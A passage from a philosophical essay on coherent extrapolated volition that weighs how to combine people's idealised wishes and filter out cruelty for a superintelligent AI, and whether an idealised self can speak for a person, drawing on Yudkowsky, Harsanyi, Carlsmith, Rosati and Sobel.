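Past moral progress doesn't reassure them either. Societies became less cruel to some groups partly because those groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and people may be able to design digital minds that never complain. The beings in Yudkowsky's example would be in the same position.

However, Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. Two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible could fail this test because they disagreed about which experiences were best. CEV requires much less agreement, because the AI would leave people alone where their volitions disagreed, as with pizza toppings in Arbital's example. People could disagree about most things and still agree that nobody should torture anyone.

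Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. If most people cared little about digital minds, and treating them well cost little, the few who did care could pay the rest to do it. But bargaining also gives people a chance to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gave her what she wanted.

### Removing cruel wishes

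Anyone who expects some cruel wishes to survive extrapolation can exclude them when combining people's wishes. The economist John Harsanyi proposed this in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He thought society should satisfy people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarians take account of other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping that person hurt someone else. Harsanyi would still count a sadist's wishes for food, friends and sleep, but not his wish to hurt people.

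By including a second step to exclude malice, Harsanyi concedes an important point to the amplifying reading, that a person could be well informed, reason carefully and still be cruel. If better information and reasoning always removed malice, he would have nothing left to exclude. He need not think such people are common, since he could exclude malice as a precaution. But if the combined result is kind, we can't treat that as evidence that reflection made everyone kind, because the filter may be the only reason for it.

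A filter against malice would also miss a lot of harm. The slave owners in Arbital's example need not want anyone to suffer. They may simply want slaves and not care what happens to them. The article's own remedy is a process in three stages that would deal with indifference too:

1. Extrapolate everyone on Earth, as though nobody were going to check the result.
2. Extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can accept or reject everyone's combined volition but can't edit it. If they accept it, the AI acts on it.
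3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out whatever parts of people would ignore the wishes or welfare of others if they had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result. If they reject this as well, the AI shuts down.

People might complain that the third stage ignores their ruthless side. Arbital replies that this side would have ignored everybody else, so it can't object to being ignored. This is neater than a list of bad motives, but it works only if the contributors are kinder than the rest of humanity. If they are just as cruel, they will accept a cruel result at the second stage, and the process will never reach the third.

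Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. His rule was that the programmers could stop the process but not steer it. Arbital suggests putting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the volunteer saw. Otherwise they might be tempted to adjust the procedure until they liked the result.

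Using an off switch repeatedly can amount to steering the outcome. If programmers can pick from n different results, they have log₂(n) bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky would let them try three procedures, which gives them about 1.6 bits. He strongly advised against trying sixteen, which would give them 4 bits.

A Last Judge could protect us from a disaster that almost anyone would recognise, but it might also reject a good future because it was unfamiliar or offended our prejudices. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, he says, would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

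### When one per cent want everyone else in hell

A small minority could be dangerous too. A note added to Arbital in 2023, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits this point to Thomas Cederborg. The note concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for handling disagreement between moral theories, in which delegates for each theory negotiate as if in a parliament. In his original version, if the delegates can't reach a deal, one of them is picked at random to be dictator.

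Suppose that 1% of people would like to create hell for everyone but themselves. They really want this and are not just saying it to get a better deal. Everyone else values heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −100. If the negotiations fail, there is a 99% chance that the dictator will be one of these others, who will create heaven at best, and a 1% chance of hell. For the 99%, failure is therefore worth at most:

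0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than an empty future. The 1% can therefore demand that all the world's resources go to their own projects in return for not creating hell, and the 99% are better off agreeing. If 2% of people wanted hell, failure would be worth −1.02 to the others, who might then accept a deal that included a little hell.

The hatreds of the three towns cancelled out because each town had as many votes as its enemy, but the 1% have power because hell is so much worse than heaven is good. They are also more dangerous than Alice, because they would enjoy carrying out their threat. She has no wish to mistreat animals for its own sake, so Bob might call her bluff.

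Yudkowsky accepts in his note that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't be relied on to notice such a problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV. One solution would be for the AI to do nothing if the negotiations failed. The 99% could then refuse a deal without risking hell, but anyone who wanted the AI to do nothing could get their way by refusing every deal.

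Another option would be to give people extra influence over wishes that concern them. The intended victims could then block a wish to send them to hell, without anyone having to decide which wishes were malicious. But we would need to decide whom a wish concerns, and a zealot who feels that his neighbour's sins concern him may claim extra influence over how his neighbour lives.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

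The main objection to all these filters is that whoever adds one imposes their own values. Yudkowsky makes the point with a thought experiment in which brilliant, cautious al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligent AI and fear that their own mistakes will ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building such an AI, so that even he would not ruin that future.

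They can't just tell Yudkowsky to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They need advice that he has some reason to take, and the best reason they can offer is that he would want them to follow the same advice. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser one, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He tries to follow that advice.

Suppose we advised these programmers to exclude antisocial wishes. They might happily agree, and then exclude women's wishes to live as men's equals, because they would apply Harsanyi's rule using their own idea of what is antisocial. This is why Yudkowsky would not write even a bill of rights into the initial procedure, although he expected humanity's extrapolated volition to add one. He guessed that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

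Arbital's third stage would be harder to abuse, because its only test is whether part of a person would ignore everybody else. For the same reason, it might not exclude much of what these programmers want. Yudkowsky describes them as willing to extrapolate other people, and they may believe that converting everyone would be for everyone's good.

A defender of filters can reply that leaving them out is also a choice. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A commenter on Arbital doubts that giving each living person equal weight is the obvious choice, and points out that people could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for giving more weight to those who have more influence now. If programmers can't avoid imposing some values, they need a reason to prefer values that let malice count in favour of burning a town's crops.

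Yudkowsky wanted a rule that programmers with opposing values could all accept, but the beings that a cruel majority might create and torture would have no say in it. Arbital itself raises the question of how we could let the majority have its way out of fairness when that would be so unfair to its victims.

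## Which changes count as correction, and is the result still the same person?

When Fred learns that the diamond is in box B, we can open the box and confirm that he was wrong before. We can check a change in someone's basic values this way only if there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants. If there are none, we need another way to tell whether a change has corrected a person or only altered them.

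Nobody thinks that a man's volition is whatever he would want after a blow to the head, but it is harder to say whether a change caused by a book counts as correction. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, yet regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about their own interests. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn that reading it would make you an egoist too. Today you would call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel you would say it had shown you a better way to live.

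Carlsmith also imagines machines that produce bliss. They reward the brain so strongly that people who spend time in them come to think nothing in life is better. We could call these people addicts, or say that they have discovered how good the bliss is. If extrapolation gives you full information, it seems to include both the novel and the machine, since leaving out either would leave something you didn't know.

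### Can the facts decide?

Perhaps a change counts as a correction whenever it comes from knowing more, whether or not the person approves of learning it. Full information helps people avoid mistakes about how to get what they want, as it would have helped Alfred with his robot puppy. It also seems a natural place to stop, since someone who knows everything has no reason to delay a decision in case they learn something new. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view but has several doubts about it.

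Joe Carlsmith notes that nobody could know everything with a human brain, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. In galaxy Joe's ideal world, light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. When he leans towards the puppies, galaxy Joe tells him he would be making a ridiculously serious mistake.

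Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But you would also agree with the egoists if you read their novel, so such agreement can't be enough to make the process trustworthy.

He also asks us to try the same exercise on Fido, an old dog. If you were deciding whether to have Fido put down, you probably wouldn't want to consult a galaxy-brained former Fido. We could also imagine turning a rock into a vast mind, but it would be strange to treat that mind's wishes as the rock's. Yudkowsky joked that he could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it swapped Fred for a potted plant and interpreted the waving of his leaves. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* claims that we have no theory of what in a person can become wise, and that CEV doesn't supply one. Without such a theory, it is hard to say why galaxy Joe should speak for Joe if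 galaxy Fido can't do the same for the dog.

Full information also leaves people's inner conflicts unresolved. If Nora knows a lot about her old partner and still doesn't know how to weigh kindness against revenge, knowing everything about him won't settle it. She would also need a way to balance her feelings about particular cases against her general principles. Carlsmith credits Nick Beckstead with the suggestion to borrow methods that work in subjects where we can check the answers, such as physics. Scientists may have good reason to prefer simple theories if the truth is often simple, but Nora doesn't have that reason to prefer simple values if there is no truth about what she should value.

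### Experience changes the judge

Railton saw that the order in which people learn things might affect what they end up wanting. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start training as a doctor. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might not have read Seneca until you were fifty, and you might then have thrown the book away.

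Rosati (1995) thinks this kind of problem undermines the ideal of a judge who can survey all the lives a person might lead. As Norlin explains the objection, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. A judge who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring one to the other.

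Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994. Suppose one model of a man spends forty years in a monastery and then forty in a city, and another does the reverse. The first may find the city unbearably loud, and the second may find the monastery dull. Sobel considers using amnesia so that each life is judged without any memory of the other. But then the monk might give the monastery 70 out of 100 while the city-dweller gives the city 80, and we can't assume that two such different people mean the same thing by their scores.

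Loeb has more practical doubts. He gives the example of a philosopher who would like to be a lifeguard, but is less keen once he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. One fact is easy to add, but learning everything relevant to a choice of career could take many lifetimes. Limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would be easier, but then what was good for him could change whenever a scientist made a discovery.

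In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a judge with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Norlin also thinks Rosati has shown only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

Yudkowsky questions whether we have to live a life to judge it correctly. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea. He wants his extrapolated self to know this, including how overwhelming the craving would be, but not to treat the craving as a reason to give him heroin. Extrapolation should use his current values to judge his possible future experiences, and those values include some concern for satisfying desires he might acquire later. On this approach, a single judge can consider the monk's contentment and the city-dweller's as facts without having to become either man.

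This would also protect you from the novel and the bliss machine, because you could know exactly how they would change you and still be against it. But it would also protect Ray, who enjoys hurting people, from becoming gentle. He could know that falling in love with somebody who hated fighting would make him gentle, and see that change the way we see heroin addiction. If we always judge new desires by old ones, we prevent experience from improving people as well as from corrupting them.

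Yudkowsky admits that he has mostly shifted Sobel's problem rather than solved it, since nobody knows how to build a judge that understands future desires without sharing them. For some experiences, that kind of understanding may be impossible. A man who has never enjoyed music can learn that other people cry at the opera, but he may still have no idea what is good about it.

Yudkowsky has a more complete answer to another of Sobel's worries, that a judge who had experienced perfection might decide that his ordinary self would be better off dead. He points out that people tend to judge things as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Suppose the judge's life is worth 1,000 and the ordinary man's is worth 10. The judge would experience a life worth 12 as a loss of 988, but the ordinary man would experience it as a gain of 2. A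 judge with an accurate model of the ordinary man would count it as a gain of 2.

### Can the person decide?

We could instead rely on the standards a person already has. If you trust calm reflection more than anger, we should model you reflecting calmly, and if you don't want the novel to influence you, we should leave it out. Yudkowsky's formula partly does this, because it extrapolates people as they would wish to be extrapolated.

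Carlsmith points out that people may be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to do. Telling them to resolve this by reflecting in the best way is like telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the disagreement by voting with the best procedure. He imagines Bob, whose choice of how to reflect might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast, and the order in which he has read certain books. We could ask Bob which choice represents him best, but his answer might depend on the same things. It also isn't obvious why his opinions about how to reflect should overrule his other desires, just as it wasn't obvious why Harriet's wish to lose her sadism should overrule the sadism.

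People can also favour bad methods. Someone might want to settle his beliefs early in life and never revise them, or be happy to look at a pattern of pixels that would hack his brain. If his present attitudes set the standard, he can't be wrong to favour these methods. Saying that he wouldn't choose them if he were wiser relies on the standards of a wiser person we haven't yet described.

### Can the improved person decide?

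It is circular to define the right way to idealise someone as whichever way their idealised self would choose, because we can't find out what that self would choose until we know how to idealise them. We could instead accept any procedure that the resulting person approves of, but Carlsmith thinks this kind of self-ratification is too easy to achieve. If a procedure makes you care about something, you will probably be glad that it did, because you now think that thing is worth caring about. The egoist novel would pass this test easily, and a brainwasher who made you care only about paperclips could also make you describe the change as an improvement.

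Without an independent truth about value, adding more checks doesn't seem to fix this, because every stopping point looks arbitrary. For example, we could have ten copies of you think for a thousand years, and only let them take steps of reasoning that ten more copies would approve after another thousand years. But Carlsmith asks why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years. If there were an independent truth about value, we could stop once further checks were unlikely to bring us closer to it.

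Yudkowsky avoided the circle differently. When a correspondent suggested that a few unusually wise people might have better volitions than everyone else, Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn what counts as wiser only from somebody's judgement of wisdom, and that you can't ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier". "Flongy" is a nonsense word, and until somebody defines it, nobody knows how to make you flongier, so we can't start by consulting your flongier self. His own procedure starts with the present Fred's definition of wisdom, uses it to model a wiser Fred, and repeats this with each new Fred's definition until the definition settles. This isn't circular, because each definition comes from a Fred that the model has already reached.

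Yudkowsky compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain from its foothills. But a landscape can have several mountains, and someone who always walks uphill could end up on any of them. Suppose you are undecided between selfishness and altruism. If your simulated self first reads an egoist novel, it may decide that wisdom means looking after yourself, and no later step will change its mind. If it first spends a year nursing the sick, it may settle just as firmly on altruism. Yudkowsky accepted that different definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and didn't mind which one people reached so long as it was a nice place to live.

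A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking "baby steps", with each improved self approving the next. The commenter thinks this is useful mainly at the start, when there are obvious problems to fix, such as the risk of extinction or violent conflict. After that, we still have to work out which kinds of idealisation are best. Even the first steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. If we began by giving Nora a month of peace and quiet, her anger might never return, and a vengeful Nora could complain that we had sided against her.

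### Choosing which self to listen to

If several well-informed versions of Nora disagree, one philosophical proposal is to let the actual Nora choose between them. There is no neutral point of view from which to compare the versions, and the only one she can occupy is her own. In deciding whether to help her old partner, she would then also be deciding what kind of person to be. The proposal leaves her completely free to decide which version has authority, even if we picture the versions voting or Nora acting as their trustee.

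Actual people may still be able to choose sensibly between idealised versions of themselves, even though we consulted those versions because actual people are ignorant and hasty. Fred doesn't need to know where the diamond is to choose an adviser who has looked in the boxes. Similarly, Nora can see that one version of her has remembered the partner's children and another has been brooding. Her choice is riskier than Fred's, though, because the vengeful version may look wiser if she chooses while she is furious, and nobody can open a box to show her the mistake.

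Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, see other people's lives vividly, and watch how different choices would turn out. He trusts this ghost partly because it is alone, isn't much cleverer than he is, and can't alter its own mind. As he imagines it copying itself, inventing new kinds of minds and building a civilisation, he trusts it less, even though it knows more. He treats all these beings as possible advisers, and thinks it is up to him whether to follow any of them.

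A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. If that is right, Ray is equally free to reject an idealised self who has become gentle.

The proposal also creates a difficulty for building a machine that acts on people's volitions, because the machine would have to either wait for Nora's choice or predict it. If her choice depends on her mood, as Bob's choice of method depends on his breakfast, the machine would have to decide which mood to go by.

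### Three tests on one reader

We could still try to distinguish correction from alteration with rules that don't mention good or bad values. Suppose Ruth helps at a night shelter six evenings a week. She reads all six chapters of the egoist novel and gives up one evening after each, until she stops going.

The first test is whether Ruth's present self would accept each step. "Present self" could mean who she is just before each chapter. The whole change could then pass, because a Ruth who goes three evenings a week may not mind going only two. Or it could mean the Ruth who hasn't opened the book. She might agree that she needs two evenings off but refuse to give up any more, so she would still go four times a week. This stricter version is close to Yudkowsky's advice to extrapolate our friends only as far as they would readily agree. But it would also have blocked a lot of moral progress.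 A slave owner might agree to whip people less often, then refuse every further step towards freeing them.

The second test is whether the method would have worked with any message. Carlsmith suggests that we should be suspicious if it would, and the pattern of pixels is an obvious example. If the novelist writes so beautifully that he could just as easily have made Ruth a nun or a gambler, none of the changes count as corrections, but if only egoism would have won her over, they all pass the test. Passing isn't much reassurance, though, because Carlsmith points out that some ideas could take over a person's mind because of their content. Failing isn't always a bad sign either, since most of us would have become attached to a different town or family if we had grown up in one.

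The third test is whether the change follows from new facts. Suppose Ruth learns from the novel that shelters like hers usually have too many volunteers on Tuesdays. We could give a model of her this fact without the story and see what it did. If it gave up Tuesdays and kept the other five evenings, only that change would be a correction. This is the clearest of the tests, but it would also refuse to count as a correction the change in a bigot who stopped despising his neighbours after reading a moving novel about them, if he learned nothing he could have written down. We would also have to decide whether what a free evening feels like is a fact. If it is, Ruth may need to read the story to learn it, and we would have the same problem as with the official who pictures the boat.

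| Test | Evenings a week Ruth still goes |
|---|---|
| The Ruth just before each chapter accepts the change | 0 |
| The original Ruth accepts every change | 4 |
| The change depends on the message | 0 if only egoism would have persuaded her, 6 if anything would have |
| The change follows from new facts | 5 |

These tests would give similar results for a selfish woman reading a novel that makes people generous. That is an advantage if we want rules that don't assume altruism is better than egoism, but any test strict enough to protect Ruth's kindness would also protect someone else's cruelty.

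If a change must pass every test, including the stricter version of the first, Ruth would give up only her Tuesdays, and only if her original self agreed. Extrapolation would then do little more than tell her which box held the diamond, much as the amplifying reading says. If we relax the tests, she can change much more, but we have less reason to say that the woman who stays home every evening speaks for the one who opened the book.

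### The case for replacement

The replacement reading doesn't depend on whether the extrapolated self is a different person. Carlsmith notes that the attitudes of galaxy Joe, his idealized self, could determine what is valuable for Joe even if the two were different people, so long as their minds were connected in the right way. Other people can also speak for us. A lawyer can represent her client because she follows his instructions, but an extrapolated self may no longer follow ours.

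Most views that base a person's good on their desires require that the goals we use to judge someone's life not be "completely alien" to their own, in the words of *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. This requirement seems even more important for a volition, which is supposed to be what the person wants.

People's goals also depend on their limitations. In a passage Murphy quotes, Sobel wrote that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman commits to one career because she doesn't have time for ten. She is loyal to a few friends because she can't be close to everyone, and she is curious because she doesn't know how things will turn out. If we model her with unlimited knowledge and intelligence, we remove the conditions in which she learned to care about these things. The modeled woman might still care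 about some of them, but we can't assume she would.

Making the changes gradually doesn't solve this problem. Ruth gave up all her evenings through steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. The model's approval doesn't solve it either, since brainwashed people approve of what happened to them. So the model may share neither the woman's goals nor the circumstances behind them, and neither its history nor its approval proves that it still represents her. In that case, she has no more reason to follow its wishes than a stranger's.

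Murphy compares Rosati's objection with one that critics made to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls justified principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society, and critics asked why real people should be bound by an agreement that only imaginary people had made. Rosati asks much the same about the desires of our imaginary, better-informed selves.

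This argument still leaves us reason to provide for our future selves. A woman of twenty can sensibly save for a pension, although she may have little in common with the woman of sixty who will spend it, because the woman of sixty will exist, will remember being twenty, and will need the money. The extrapolated woman, however, may never exist, and only the actual woman will have to live with what we do on her behalf.

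The argument starts from Rosati's claim that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) argues that none of her five arguments for this claim succeeds. If he is right, friendship might be good for a man who is too depressed ever to care about it, but we would still need a reason to call it part of his volition.

Rosati complains that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu's more useful reply is that a person's ideals are among their motives. The blunt woman's idealised self feels the hurt she causes her friends. If the woman has always wished she were better at noticing other people's feelings, she has a reason of her own to listen to this more sensitive self. If she is content to be blunt, she has no such reason, and the replacement reading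 still applies to her. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their idealised selves wanted for them, and the answer could well differ from person to person.

Even a stranger can be worth listening to if she knows more than we do. This fits Yudkowsky's view that our distant future selves should have more power to warn us than to instruct us. He imagines that those selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now.

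But galaxy Joe also warned that creating the puppies would be a terrible mistake. If he can veto the puppies and everything else that Carlsmith understands, he will get his mirrors without ever ordering them. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to a volition that nobody understood, but he would want a reason he could understand. "Otherwise," he wrote, "it is hard for me to remember why I care."
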